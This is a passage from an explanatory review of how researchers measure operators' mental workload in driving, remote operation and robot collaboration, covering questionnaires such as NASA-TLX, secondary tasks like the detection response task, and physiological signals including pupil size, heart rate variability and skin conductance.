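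- *Construction and evaluation of a predictive model for high mental workload risk*, about nurses, puts the cut-off at 65 because the average in earlier studies of nurses was 65.24.

An average physician's workload is "rather high" on the surgical bands, and an average nurse's is "high". If nurses' scores are spread evenly around their average, about half of all nurses would count as at risk under the nursing cut-off, whatever their actual risk. The remote operator's raw score is below that cut-off, but her weighted score is above it. None of the three limits is based on evidence about when people start to make dangerous mistakes.

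### Other rating scales

Several other scales address some of these faults. In Instantaneous Self-Assessment, the operator answers a single question repeatedly during the task. The answers show how workload changes over time, so the assistant's ten bad minutes would stand out from the quiet fifty. But each question interrupts the operator, and the interruption may be least welcome at the moments that matter most. An operator who doesn't answer may be overloaded or may just have missed the question.

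The Driving Activity Load Index is a version of NASA-TLX for driving. It suits studies of drivers better than a general questionnaire, but its scores are not interchangeable with NASA-TLX scores. This makes it less useful for comparing groups such as drivers in cars and remote drivers at desks, unless both groups fill in the same form.

The Multiple Resources Questionnaire (MRQ) is based on Wickens's multiple resource theory. Each of its 17 items covers one kind of processing, such as recognising spoken words, reading, judging positions or holding something in short-term memory. Operators rate how much they used each kind, from 0 (no use) to 4 (extreme use). If an operator reports extreme use of reading and hardly any use of hearing, a designer has reason to try spoken messages. A high frustration rating on NASA-TLX would not suggest that change. The MRQ's creators say that their list of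 resources is incomplete, and few researchers have tested the questionnaire.

On a single-item effort scale, the operator rates only how much effort a task took. These scales are quick enough to use after every trial, and *Investigating the Task Load* cites Hendy and colleagues, who suggest that one rating can estimate workload well. However, a single rating doesn't show where the load came from. Babaei and colleagues object to using the Rating Scale Mental Effort, a well-known scale of this type, to measure workload, because its author designed it to measure perceived effort. This objection is weaker if workload is defined as effort.

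### How researchers use the questionnaire

Babaei and colleagues examined how researchers in human-computer interaction use these scales. They searched the papers of CHI, the field's main conference, from 1981 to 2020 and found 311 full papers that measured mental workload. Of the 270 published from 2011 onwards, all but two used NASA-TLX. They drew a random sample of 75 papers for close reading and excluded one that gave no details of its NASA-TLX results.

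Only 14 papers stated that they used Raw TLX and two that they used weights, which leaves 58 that stated neither. Five reported how people filled in the form. The format matters because Hart and Staveland found that people gave ratings about 7 points higher on a computer than on paper. Ratings in the two formats rose and fell together, so the difference is harmless within a study that uses only one, but it could mislead someone who compares an old interface tested on paper with a new one tested on a tablet.

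Fourteen papers changed the number of points on the scales. Seven used 7 points, four used 10, two used 20 and one used 11. Some of the teams with 7-point scales may have copied an error from NASA's website, where one version of the questionnaire describes the scales as having 7 points. Five papers added scales of their own, such as annoyance or fatigue. Twenty never calculated an overall score, six compared only some of the six scales, and two treated mental demand as the whole of mental workload. The authors used 22 different terms for what they were measuring.

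With a sample of this size, the proportions could be off by about ten percentage points, and the papers are from one conference and stop at 2020. Researchers have also changed the scale outside that field and period. In *Assist-As-Needed* (2025), a study of a robot that helps people with dementia take their medication, participants rated each item from 1 to 10, and the researchers converted the result to a 0–100 scale. A single answer can then take only ten values, about 11 points apart, instead of 21 values 5 points apart. Said and colleagues dropped physical demand because reading a patient monitor takes no physical effort. That reason is sensible, but dropping the item would raise the remote operator's raw score from 51.7 to 60 without any change in her job. *Design Matters* (2025) adds that studies also differ in how they draw the scale and round answers, and that these choices may bias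 the results.

### A test with 100 people

Babaei and colleagues then ran an online experiment to see whether NASA-TLX and the MRQ work on a typical computer task. Of the 188 people who started, 100 finished, and a fault in saving the data left usable data from 98. Groups of letters lit up in turn, and people typed sentences using only the space bar, which they pressed when the group they wanted was lit. Half the participants had one second per group, and the others had half a second. Everyone typed in two rounds and filled in both questionnaires after each, without weights for NASA-TLX.

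The two questionnaires, the NASA-TLX and the MRQ, barely agreed. Their scores had a correlation of 0.23, where 1 would mean that they ranked people identically, so one ranking accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. In a further analysis, the NASA-TLX scales grouped together and the MRQ items formed separate groups, so the two questionnaires probably measure different things. Ratings also disagree with performance and bodily measures. In *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, Matthews, De Winter and Hancock treat this disagreement as a reason to doubt that workload is a single thing.

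Neither questionnaire detected the difference in difficulty. The average raw score was lower for the hard version (48) than for the easy one (52), when it should have been higher, although the difference could easily be chance. The average MRQ score was higher for the hard version (1.56) than for the easy one (1.42), but that difference was not significant either. The sample was larger than in most studies in the field, which makes the failure more worrying.

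The hard version may not have been very hard, though. The researchers checked the difficulty by counting how many groups lit up for each character typed, which averaged 11.81 in the hard version and 5.64 in the easy one. But each group stayed lit for half as long in the hard version. Multiplying the averages by the time per group gives about 5.9 seconds per character for the hard version and 5.6 for the easy one. People missed more of their chances at the higher speed, but the chances came more often, so they typed almost as fast and may have felt about equally loaded. Each person also tried only one version and couldn't compare the two, although Hart and Staveland's account of how people rate suggests that they are best at this kind of comparison.

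NASA-TLX can detect larger differences. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* reviews studies that use a set of simultaneous tasks modelled on a cockpit. Across 19 papers, the average score was 25.3 for easy versions of the tasks and 62.8 for hard ones. Individual papers' averages ranged from 10 to 56 for easy versions and from 45 to 77 for hard ones, so an average of 50 could have come from either.

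The results for reliability were better. Babaei and colleagues used Cronbach's alpha to measure how consistent the items within each questionnaire were with one another. NASA-TLX scored 0.74 and the MRQ 0.81, both above the usual minimum of 0.7. To test stability, they had participants do an unrelated memory task before each round of typing, once in an easy version and once in a hard one, and told them to rate only the typing. The average raw score was 49.9 after the easy memory task and 50.6 after the hard one, so there was no sign that the memory task had influenced the ratings. This is only weak evidence against the context effects that Hart describes, because a questionnaire that misses real differences will also produce stable scores.

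Typing speed correlated only weakly with scores on NASA-TLX (−0.23) and the MRQ (−0.16), with people who reported more workload tending to type slightly slower. Babaei and colleagues advise against using either questionnaire to predict performance. They ask researchers to report their definition of workload, the version of the scale they used, how people filled it in, and whether they applied weights. They also stress that one online experiment with one typing method can't invalidate a questionnaire.

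### Why researchers still use it

NASA-TLX takes less than a minute without the weights and needs no sensors, and NASA offers both a paper version and an app. A team that can't afford an eye tracker can still ask the six questions after every test, and leaving them out of an hour-long trial would be hard to justify.

The NASA-TLX also allows comparisons with hundreds of earlier studies, although this advantage is partly an accident. Babaei and colleagues cite De Winter, who suggests that the questionnaire became popular because NASA published it and stayed popular because everyone already used it. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of scales for research on people and robots, lists it as meeting only 38% of the database's guidelines for developing a scale. A flawed scale would still be useful for comparison if everyone used it in the same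 way, but each team that drops an item or invents a 10-point version reduces that benefit.

Within a single study, ratings often change in the expected direction. Said and colleagues pooled 1,160 questionnaires from anaesthesia and intensive-care staff who had looked briefly at patient monitors and then had to recall or diagnose the patient's condition. Scores were higher when the researchers distracted people with simple sums, and lower when people answered correctly or felt confident. Part of the link with confidence is built in, because people use one of the five scales to rate how well they think they did. The effect of distraction is better evidence, because the researchers controlled the distraction.

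The strongest reason to keep the questionnaire is that only it shows how the work felt, since a comfortable operator and a nearly exhausted one can get the same results. Hart and Staveland also argue that felt workload changes what people do. Operators who believe they are overloaded may drop tasks, rush their answers or settle for a lower standard, even when the demands are low. Such an operator's ratings might explain why she had stopped checking the side camera when a count of requests per hour would not.

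## Measuring performance and spare capacity

Performance measures, unlike ratings, don't depend on what the operator reports. Researchers need to score the main task and any secondary task separately, because only the secondary task gives an idea of how much capacity the operator has left.

### The main task

The first three measures below are common for vehicles and the other four for robots:

| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
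|---|---|---|
| Lane-position variability | How much the distance from the lane centre varies, usually as a standard deviation | A vehicle that stays half a metre too far left all the way gets a perfect score of zero |
| Time to collision | Gap to the obstacle ÷ closing speed, often reported as the minimum | A driver who follows far too closely at a matching speed never gets a bad value |
| Peak braking | The strongest deceleration | Hard braking can mean a late reaction or a prompt one to a sudden hazard |
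| Completion time | How long the robot's task takes | Rushing improves it |
| Collisions | How often the robot hits something | The count is often zero on easy and fairly hard tasks alike |
| Path error | Average distance between the planned and actual routes | A sensible detour counts as error |
| Idle time | How long a robot stands waiting for instructions | A robot driving the wrong way isn't idle |

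A car 40 metres behind a lorry and closing at 10 metres a second has a time to collision of four seconds. Idle time matters most when one person supervises several robots, and measuring it helps estimate fan-out, the number of robots one operator can keep working effectively.

All of these measures can stay the same as an operator nears her limit, because she compensates. A remote driver who slows down and concentrates harder in roadworks may hit nothing and keep her lane-position variability at 20 centimetres, the same as on an empty road. The driving data would show that she slowed down, but might not show that she was concentrating harder.

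When automation is steering, lane-position variability reflects the car's performance rather than the driver's. In *Boring but Demanding*, Mishler and Chen consider such measures unsuitable for automated driving and instead score people on how well they spot hazards, which is closer to a supervising driver's job.

Whether a study finds an effect of workload can also depend on what it measures. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), 57 people took over from a simulated automated car nine times each, with seven seconds to avoid a crash ahead. Until each takeover request came, they did a memory task at one of three levels of difficulty. The memory task significantly reduced the minimum time to collision but did not significantly change peak braking or steering. Heavier traffic changed all three, so the braking and steering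 measures could detect a difference.

### The logic of spare capacity

One way to measure an operator's workload is to give her a second task. The more of her capacity the main task takes up, the worse she should do on the second. According to *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload*, this is the oldest way to measure workload.

Adding a second task measures spare capacity only if the operator puts the main job first, both tasks draw on the same mental resources, and the operator's total capacity stays the same. If Young and Stanton are right that capacity shrinks when demand is low, a poor score on the second task could mean that the main job was too easy. This would be most problematic when measuring the workload of people who supervise automation.

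The second task also has to compete with the main task for the mental capacity being measured. In *Unwinding Rotations Reduces VR Sickness in Nonsimulated Immersive Telepresence* (2025), people used a telepresence robot to inspect a site. Their main score was the number of devices they marked correctly, and their secondary score was the number of aliens they marked in the surroundings. Research assistants who did not know the hypotheses checked the aliens against screenshots. The set-up resembles a real inspection, where the operator should also notice faults that nobody told her to look for. But a low alien count could mean either that the person had no attention to spare or that they were looking the other way.

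### The detection response task

A buzz on the skin avoids that problem, since people can feel it wherever they are looking. It is one of the signals used in the detection response task, which ISO (2016) standardised for driving as ISO 17488. The signals come at unpredictable intervals of 3 to 5 seconds, and the driver responds with a button attached to a finger (Stojmenova and Sodnik, 2018, *Detection-Response Task*).

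The standard covers lights and vibration. The light can be on a head mount in front of one eye or at a fixed point near the edge of the driver's view, where a driver checking a mirror may miss it. For vibration, researchers usually tape a small motor near the collarbone. Some teams use sounds instead, but the standard gives no guidance on which sound to choose.

A response counts as valid if it comes between 100 and 2,500 milliseconds after the signal starts. Stojmenova and Sodnik cite early work that put the fastest possible response to a sound at about 109 milliseconds, so a press before 100 milliseconds is almost certainly an accident. A press after 2,500 milliseconds counts as a miss. Researchers report the average reaction time of the valid responses and the hit rate, which is the number of valid responses divided by the number of signals.

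People generally respond fastest to sounds and slowest to lights, and they respond faster to stronger signals. A reaction time of 400 milliseconds in one laboratory therefore doesn't mean the same thing as 400 milliseconds in another. The useful measure is how much the reaction time changes when the same person responds to the same signal while doing a different task.

The signal should not use the same channel as the interface under test, because the two would compete, as a light does with a busy screen or a buzz with a vibrating seat. Busy hands also interfere with the measurement. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) used the vibrating version while people reviewed computer code with an AI model, and discarded responses from the moments when they were querying the model. A robot operator with both hands on the controls could miss a buzz for the same reason, without being mentally overloaded.

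The hit rate is often the weaker of the two scores. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, compared three versions of the task and found that people who were not driving caught nearly every signal, so their hit rates could not separate easy conditions from hard ones. The same problem can occur with drivers. In *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands*, an on-road comparison of manual and partly automated driving, the average hit rate was 96% in manual mode, which left almost no room for a higher score. NHTSA also found that two minutes of data gave the best sensitivity, but that period contains only about 30 signals, so one miss lowers the hit rate by more than three percentage points.

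### A worked example

Suppose a driver does the task for four minutes in a parked car and then for four minutes while supervising a partly automated one. Afterwards a friend teases her about her slow reactions, and she does a third run on the same road in the same traffic. The numbers are invented:

| | Parked | Supervising | Supervising, after the teasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | 60 | 60 | 60 |
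| Presses before 100 ms | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Misses | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Valid responses | 59 | 54 | 58 |
| Hit rate | 98.3% | 90% | 96.7% |
| Average reaction time | 320 ms | 410 ms | 330 ms |

The usual reading of the first two columns is that supervising took up capacity, because she was 90 milliseconds slower and missed more signals. Her average response time understates the difference because it leaves out the six misses. If she had answered each missed signal after 2,400 milliseconds, her average would have been 609 milliseconds.

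In the third run, the driver responded to the buzz more quickly because she was waiting for it with her finger ready and watching the road less. Her responses make supervising look almost as easy as sitting in a parked car, although neither the road nor her ability had changed. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and judge a careful driver overloaded because she ignores the buzz while a lorry merges.

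Researchers try to prevent this by telling people to put driving first. In a manual drive, they can also check whether lane keeping got worse. That check is useless when the automation is on, so they need to record eye movements or include hazards for the driver to detect.

The example also has no manual drive for comparison. The parked run shows that supervising a car is harder than not driving, but not whether automation made driving easier.

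### Slow responses with two explanations

In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) compared manual driving with partial automation. They took 30 people who had never used partial automation onto two motorways near Salt Lake City, one straight and busy, the other winding through mountains. Each person drove both roads manually and with partial automation, wearing a buzzer on the forearm. The participants then commuted in the car for six to eight weeks and repeated the test.

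The researchers predicted that drivers would respond faster to the buzzer if automation reduced their workload. Drivers instead responded more slowly, which the researchers interpreted as drivers paying more attention to the road. After the weeks of practice, responses with automation became faster, and the researchers concluded that drivers now paid less attention on the simpler motorway. Practice with the buzzer probably does not explain this change by itself, because response times in manual driving did not fall in the same way.

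But some researchers have interpreted slow responses under automation as a sign of too little attention. Biondi (2024), in *Adopting Stimulus Detection Tasks for Cognitive Workload Assessment*, admits that he and his colleagues did so in their own on-road study because they started from theories of underload. Others attributed similar results to drowsiness or to the extra work of supervising the automation. The psychomotor vigilance task, a very similar test, is a common measure of sleepiness. People respond to a signal every 2 to 10 seconds, usually for ten minutes and with nothing else to do, and drowsy people respond more slowly. A driver may therefore respond slowly because of either high workload or drowsiness.

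*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants. On behavioural measures, people did worse with partial automation by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, a small effect. Nearly all of these measures were reaction times in the detection response task. If reaction times had a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, the slowdown would be about 13 milliseconds. Only two of the eight studies with such measures found a significant difference on their own, and the researchers found signs that studies with null results on workload were less likely to be published.

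Changes in reaction time during a drive are more informative than the average. Vasta and Biondi describe two one-hour simulator studies that found no overall difference in reaction time between automated and manual driving. In one, with 58 people, the automation group responded faster than the manual group for the first ten minutes. In the other, with 48, the automation group became slower after 40 minutes. Together, these results fit underload better than the explanation that supervising is harder than driving, which should slow responses from the start. However, the pattern combines two separate experiments.

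Biondi recommends considering the driver's experience and the type of task, and collecting other evidence that could prove the favoured explanation wrong. Reaction times can show that something has changed, but they can't distinguish overload from underload alone.

### The n-back task

The memory task in the takeover experiment by Liang and colleagues was an n-back task, in which people must remember recent items while new ones keep arriving. In the spoken version that Stojmenova and Sodnik describe, the driver hears a series of digits and repeats the latest one at 0-back, the one before it at 1-back, and the one before that at 2-back. If the digits are 4, 7, 1, 9, a driver doing 2-back says nothing after the first two, "4" after the 1, and "7" after the 9. In other versions, people press a button when the current item matches the one *n* steps earlier. Liang and colleagues used the changing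 position of a blue box as the item.

Researchers normally use the n-back to impose load and the detection response task to measure it. *BlurDriving* (2026), a virtual-reality driving study, used a spoken n-back because its difficulty is easy to adjust and it leaves the eyes free for the road. Participants answered with buttons on the steering wheel. The two tasks can also run together. In NHTSA's evaluation, 1-back worsened responses to the detection task's signals more than 0-back. Tuning a radio worsened them more than either, but it also occupies the eyes and a hand, so mental load may not explain all of the extra delay.

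Researchers can check a workload test by first trying it on tasks that impose a known load. ISO (2019) specifies such calibration tasks for studies of in-vehicle systems. If a simulator test doesn't distinguish an easy memory task from a hard one, it is unlikely to detect a difference in workload between two dashboards.

The same task can be used to measure workload or to add to it, which makes papers easy to misread. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) used a peripheral detection task, the forerunner of the detection response task, to give people something to do while the car drove itself. A low score might show that the driver was busy, but the task itself contributed to her workload.

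Adding an n-back task doesn't always increase load. *When Context Dominates* (2026), a study of takeovers, found lower workload ratings and weaker bodily signs of load with an n-back or conversation than with no extra task. The researchers suggest that watching the automation with nothing else to do takes attention, and that a structured task gave people something to focus on. If a study labels its groups "high load" and "low load" based only on whether they did an n-back, the labels may be reversed.

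### When the extra task changes the job

Any secondary task gives the operator more to do. Stojmenova and Sodnik tested how much the detection response task disturbs driving. Drivers followed a simulated motorway at a set speed with no signals, then with lights, vibration or sounds, each time with and without an n-back task. Average speed barely changed, but acceleration varied more with all three kinds of signal, and speed varied more with lights and vibration. Drivers also took longer over the n-back task.

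Participants' pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort, did not differ significantly in size with and without the signals. Stojmenova and Sodnik conclude that the method adds no mental load. That conclusion is too strong, because a pupil measurement could miss a small effect, and Biondi cites a study that did find one. For most comparisons, the disturbance is tolerable if every condition includes the same signals. It is a bigger problem when engineers also want to measure how long a task takes, because the signals lengthen it. They should time the task in a separate run.

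For a monitoring job, the extra task may instead improve performance. Mishler and Chen had 117 people, mostly students, watch a 45-minute video of a partly automated drive and press a key whenever an oncoming car crossed the centre line. A car came about every two seconds, and 68 of the 1,350 crossed. One group did nothing else. A second group also answered eight spoken yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, such as whether January is the first month of the year. A third group answered eight about the road, such as whether the speed limit was 55.

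The general-knowledge group detected 98.0% of the hazards, compared with 94.5% in each of the other groups. That is about 1.4 missed hazards per person instead of 3.7. Response times slowed during the drive in all three groups, so the questions did not remove every sign of fading vigilance. Mishler and Chen think the road questions also made people more alert, but cancelled the benefit by making them look for signs instead of watching the traffic. Their participants risked nothing by missing a car on a video, so the benefit may differ on a real road.

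If eight easy questions can improve monitoring, the buzzes of a detection response task might too. At one buzz every four seconds, the task would deliver about 675 in 45 minutes. Mishler and Chen note that helpful secondary tasks have mostly been brief and occasional, while harmful ones tend to be continuous and to burden memory. The detection response task is continuous but hardly uses memory, so its effect on a bored supervisor is hard to predict. It may keep the supervisor alert and so mask the underload that the researchers want to measure.

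One way to test whether the buzzer itself affects how many hazards supervisors miss is to show the same rare hazards to two groups, only one of which has the buzzer, and compare their misses. The surprise memory test that Jalal Eddine and colleagues gave after their simulator drives could not interfere with the driving, because participants didn't know about it beforehand. However, it can surprise each person only once, and someone who remembers a billboard may still not notice a hazard in time.

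## Reading workload from the eyes, heart, skin and brain

Bodily signals can show how an operator's load changes from minute to minute without interrupting her with questions or a buzzer, but none of them responds only to mental workload. Several mainly reflect arousal, the body's general level of activation, which also rises with fear, heat and physical effort. The nervous system regulates arousal through its sympathetic branch, which prepares the body for action, and its parasympathetic branch, which calms it down.

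Lohani, Payne and Strayer (2019), in *A Review of Psychophysiological Measures to Assess Cognitive States in Real-World Driving*, list the usual changes in drivers, though they describe the findings on the heart and on alpha power as mixed:

| Signal | As workload rises | With drowsiness or fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil size | Larger | Smaller |
| Heart rate | Faster | Slower |
| Variation between heartbeats | Less | More |
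| Skin conductance | Higher | Lower |
| Alpha power in the brain | Lower | Higher |
| Theta power in the brain | Higher | Changes, direction unclear |
| Oxygen-rich blood at the front of the brain | More | Less |

The last column of the table describes tired people, but an underloaded operator may be wide awake. Almost all of these signals may therefore be less useful for detecting underload than the table suggests. For example, a supervisor might plan her holiday in front of a quiet screen, and the sensors can't distinguish that mental effort from effort spent on her job.

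Two reviews from 2025 cover other kinds of work. *Capturing Mental Workload Through Physiological Sensors in Human–Robot Collaboration* compares 25 studies, most with 10 to 20 participants. *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* (Diarra, Theurel and Paty, 2025) compares 35 studies of people doing real or realistic jobs. It excludes driving, and some of its "real-world" settings were simulators. Both reviews mostly report which studies found a change, so they are a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size.

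### Pupil size

An eye tracker films the eye with an infrared camera, and software measures the pupil's diameter. In a 1966 experiment, Daniel Kahneman and Jackson Beatty gave people a string of digits to remember, one per second. Their pupils widened with each digit and narrowed again as they repeated the digits back. The widening starts 100 to 200 milliseconds after the mental work begins and fades soon after it ends, according to *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* (Bend, Gödker and colleagues, 2026). Researchers usually subtract the diameter just before the task from the diameter during it, so a pupil that widens from 3.2 to 3.5 millimetres scores 0.3.

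Light also changes pupil size, often by more than workload does. Suppose a driver on a dark road meets a lorry on a narrow bridge. Her workload rises, which should widen her pupils, but the headlights narrow them. A researcher with only the pupil data would conclude that she had relaxed. *Pupil response as an indicator of hazard perception during simulator driving* explains that light and mental effort act mainly on different muscles in the iris, but a camera records only their combined effect on pupil size.

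*Influence of Vehicle Speed on the Characteristics of Driver's Eye Movement* describes six drivers entering a road tunnel. By day, their pupils widened once they were inside. At night, their pupils narrowed as they approached the lit entrance and widened again inside. Changes in light also affect the pupils of remote operators indoors, because the brightness of displays varies, as *Sensitivity of the Spatial Distribution of Fixations* points out. When a remote assistant switches from a dark camera view to a white map, her pupils will shrink even if her workload stays the same.

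Pupil size is a much better measure of workload in steady light. In *Beyond visual comfort*, a study of office lighting, pupil size distinguished more demanding tasks from less demanding ones in both brighter and dimmer rooms, although everyone did the tasks in the same order. Lohani and colleagues rate the measure as highly suitable for the laboratory but poorly suited to real roads.

Several indices are meant to reduce the effect of light by measuring how the pupil fluctuates instead of how wide it is. *What's on your mind?* (Gomaa, Rupp and colleagues, 2022) describes how these indices developed. The first, the index of cognitive activity, is patented. An open alternative followed, but it works only if the head stays still. Its successor, the low/high index of pupillary activity (LHIPA), has fewer restrictions. It compares slow fluctuations with fast ones. The slow ones partly reflect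 adaptation to light and the fast ones mental effort, according to *Multimodal Physiological Assessment of Contact-Rich Physical Human–Robot Interaction Under Varying Environmental Conditions* (Chen, Wang and Deng, 2026). The LHIPA falls as load rises.

In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, LHIPA did not differ significantly between lighting levels of 200, 500 and 1,000 lux, each held steady during a trial. This is encouraging, but the researchers did not vary how much thinking the task required, so a measure insensitive to both light and workload would have given the same result. Gomaa and colleagues considered the index more suitable for driving than its predecessor and used it with 45 people in a simulator. They left out traffic and changes in the surroundings, so neither study shows how headlights or tunnels affect the index.

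*Let Complexity Bring Clarity* notes that small pupils can be a sign of low vigilance or sleepiness. In steady light, they might therefore indicate underload. But Bend and colleagues describe two experiments in which pupils were widest at moderate difficulty and narrower when the task became very hard. In one of them, people's workload ratings kept rising while their pupils shrank. So a small pupil could mean that an operator is either nearly asleep or overloaded.

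### Blinks and gaze

Eye-tracking software counts a blink when it briefly cannot detect either pupil. A typical adult blinks about 12 times a minute, for about a third of a second each time. The software also records fixations, the periods when the eyes rest on one spot.

Bend and colleagues had 50 people drive an electric car in a simulator, on easy stretches of road and on harder ones with sharper turns and more to do. On the harder stretches, drivers made 1.5 fewer blinks per minute, and their fixations lasted 12 milliseconds longer. Each stretch took about 78 seconds, so they made about two fewer blinks per stretch. An effect of that size can help compare two designs across many drivers, but it can't show whether one driver is overloaded on one stretch of road.

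People tend to blink less when a task requires them to keep watching something and more when it turns their attention inwards. A remote driver may hardly blink while looking for a gap at a busy junction, then blink often while working out another route in her head, though both tasks are demanding. The results in the two reviews differ in the same way. Surgeons blinked less under high load, while people who did sums aloud as they assembled parts blinked more.

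Fixations are just as ambiguous. Bend and colleagues cite a puzzle-game experiment in which harder thinking led to fewer, longer fixations, while busier visuals led to more frequent, shorter ones. In the robot-collaboration review, two studies found more fixations per minute as the work got harder, and a third found no such link.

Researchers often measure how widely the gaze spreads with entropy. If *p* is the share of time that the eyes spend on each area, then

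entropy = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*

An assistant who divides her time equally between four camera views has an entropy of 2 bits. If she spends 85% of it on the front camera and 5% on each of the others, her entropy drops to about 0.85 bits. She could be overloaded and her attention may have narrowed, or she could be using good judgement because the problem is in front of the vehicle. Diarra and colleagues report that entropy tends to rise with difficulty, though some studies find otherwise. To interpret entropy well, a researcher needs to know where the operator should be looking.

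Blink length is a more useful measure of underload than the number of blinks, since long blinks are a strong sign of fatigue. Bend and colleagues discarded any gap longer than a second because it could be a brief sleep. This makes sense in a study of workload, but it removes the clearest evidence of underload. Long fixations are less helpful because they may mean that a driver is thinking hard or just staring. In another experiment that they cite, fixations were longer in highly automated driving than in manual driving, although people rated the automated drive as the least demanding.

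### Heart rate and its variability

Electrodes on the chest record an electrical spike at each heartbeat. An average interval of 800 milliseconds between spikes gives a heart rate of 75 beats a minute. At rest, the parasympathetic branch of the nervous system slows the heart and makes the intervals vary, partly in time with breathing. Mental effort tends to weaken this influence, so the heart speeds up and beats more evenly.

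A common measure of the variation is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences. Suppose four intervals in a row last 800, 820, 790 and 810 milliseconds:

1. The differences between neighbours are 20, −30 and 20.
2. Their squares are 400, 900 and 400, which average 566.7.
3. The square root of 566.7 is 23.8, so the RMSSD is about 24 milliseconds.

These four intervals last 3.2 seconds in total, which may not cover a single breath. A recording that catches only an in-breath will give a different result from one that covers the whole cycle. Errors also matter more in a short recording. If the sensor misses the beat between the second and third intervals, they merge into one of 1,610 milliseconds, and the RMSSD jumps to 805. Even in a five-minute recording with about 370 beats, one missed beat would raise it from 24 to about 64. Researchers therefore record for at least about a minute,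 often five, and have to find and correct faulty beats before calculating the RMSSD.

Another measure, the LF/HF ratio, divides slow fluctuations in heart rhythm by fast ones. Many researchers treat it as the balance between the sympathetic and parasympathetic branches, and both 2025 reviews list it as a workload measure. Lohani and colleagues object that the ratio doesn't separate the two branches, since both influence the slow fluctuations, and their objection is a good reason to prefer RMSSD.

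Researchers disagree on whether heart rate variability is a better measure of workload than heart rate. Diarra and colleagues consider it more sensitive, and one of their office studies found that RMSSD, a measure of variability, fell under load while heart rate did not change significantly. But Lohani and colleagues describe a motorway study in which heart rate clearly distinguished driving without an extra task from driving with one, while the variability measures did so less well or not at all. In a simulator study by Gomaa and colleagues, drivers did a spoken *n*-back task at three levels of difficulty. Heart rate and RMSSD separated the easiest level from the harder two, but not the middle level from the hardest, so neither is likely to show how close a busy operator is to her limit.

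The results for people who work with robots are weaker still. In the robot-collaboration review, three studies found no significant difference in heart rate between conditions, and two linked heart rate to load. Some studies found a higher RMSSD when people assembled parts by hand than when a robot helped. Manual work may have been less stressful, or people's minds may have wandered more while they did it.

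Biton, Cohen and Shoval (2026), in *Feedback modalities in human-cobot collaboration*, had 79 students guide a ball along a path by pulling a string while a robot pulled in the other direction. The students tried five kinds of guidance, and the best was a display that marked the ball's next target with a red circle. It cut the average time from 2.05 minutes without guidance to 1.23, and 77% of the students rated it comfortable, compared with 33% without guidance. But it also produced the highest average stress index, a score based on heartbeat intervals, at 12.10 compared with 10.42 for on-screen arrows.

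The researchers suggest that better guidance may demand more of people, and that the resulting activation is not necessarily harmful. But the recordings lasted only about 80 to 130 seconds and were shortest for the fastest display. The index depends partly on the gap between the longest and shortest intervals, which tends to grow with recording time, so a shorter recording can make a task look more stressful. Recording length can't be the whole explanation, because the index was also higher without guidance, when the recordings were longest, than with the arrows. Everyone also tried the five versions in the same order, and average RMSSD barely differed, ranging from 44.0 to 46.2 milliseconds. In a simpler task, where the students took turns with the robot, none of the heart measures differed significantly.

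Physical work confounds heart rate as a measure of mental workload. A worker who lifts a gearbox from a pallet may go from 70 to 105 beats a minute without having to think. Diarra and colleagues report limits from a study of 28 factory workers that class 100 to 125 beats a minute as moderate workload, but these limits are meant to cover physical and mental work together. They also report that heart rate has varied by up to 50% in field studies and by no more than 10% in laboratories. From a resting rate of 70, that is 35 beats a minute compared with 7. A mental effect that is easy to see at a desk could therefore be undetectable on a factory floor. Talking can also interfere because it changes breathing, and remote assistants may talk for much of their shift.

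Heart measures can show declining arousal. Lohani and colleagues describe a three-hour drive during which drivers' heart rates fell, although they reported being more vigilant by the end. In an on-road study, heart rate was lower and heart rate variability (measured as RMSSD) was higher when a partly automated car was driving. However, variability can also rise when people lose motivation to continue a difficult task, so high variability doesn't prove that the task was easy.

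### Skin conductance

Sweat makes skin conduct electricity better. A sensor applies a small voltage between two electrodes, usually on the hand, and divides the current by the voltage. If half a volt produces a current of 2 microamperes, the conductance is 4 microsiemens. Researchers distinguish the slowly changing level from the brief rises that follow a particular event. Only the sympathetic branch controls the sweat glands, so conductance is a purer measure of arousal than heart rate.

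Skin conductance is one of the more consistent signals of mental workload. In an on-road study that Lohani and colleagues describe, it rose step by step as a spoken task became harder, in drivers in their twenties, forties and sixties. The robot-collaboration review cites two studies in which it rose with the complexity of assembly work and was generally lower when a robot helped. But some people hardly respond at all, and the response takes one to three seconds to appear. A car at 60 miles an hour travels between 27 and 80 metres in that time.

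Heat is the main problem with using skin conductance to measure workload. Chen and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm along a path on a corrugated board under 18 combinations of temperature, noise and light. The average tracing error stayed between 8.4 and 8.7 millimetres at all three temperatures, but skin conductance was much lower at 18 °C than at 24 or 30 °C. Temperature accounted for about 61% of the variance in the conductance scores, while noise and light made no significant difference.

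Chen and colleagues conclude that people kept up their performance by using more physiological effort to suppress their discomfort. A simpler explanation is that people sweat more when they are warmer. The participants rated their comfort but not their workload, so nothing else in the experiment shows that they were working harder. Each temperature was also tested on a separate day, so anything else that differed between visits could have affected the results. The clearest difference was between a cool room and an ordinary one, not between an ordinary room and a hot one. An engineer who tests one control panel on a chilly morning and another on a mild afternoon could therefore find a difference that has nothing to do with the panels.

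Sleepy people have lower skin conductance, which might help to detect underload. But a nervous passenger with nothing to do may have high conductance. One simulator study found higher conductance in automated driving than in manual driving, and Lohani and colleagues suggest that this was because people trusted the automation less. If so, using conductance to measure workload would overestimate it in an idle driver.

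### Brain waves

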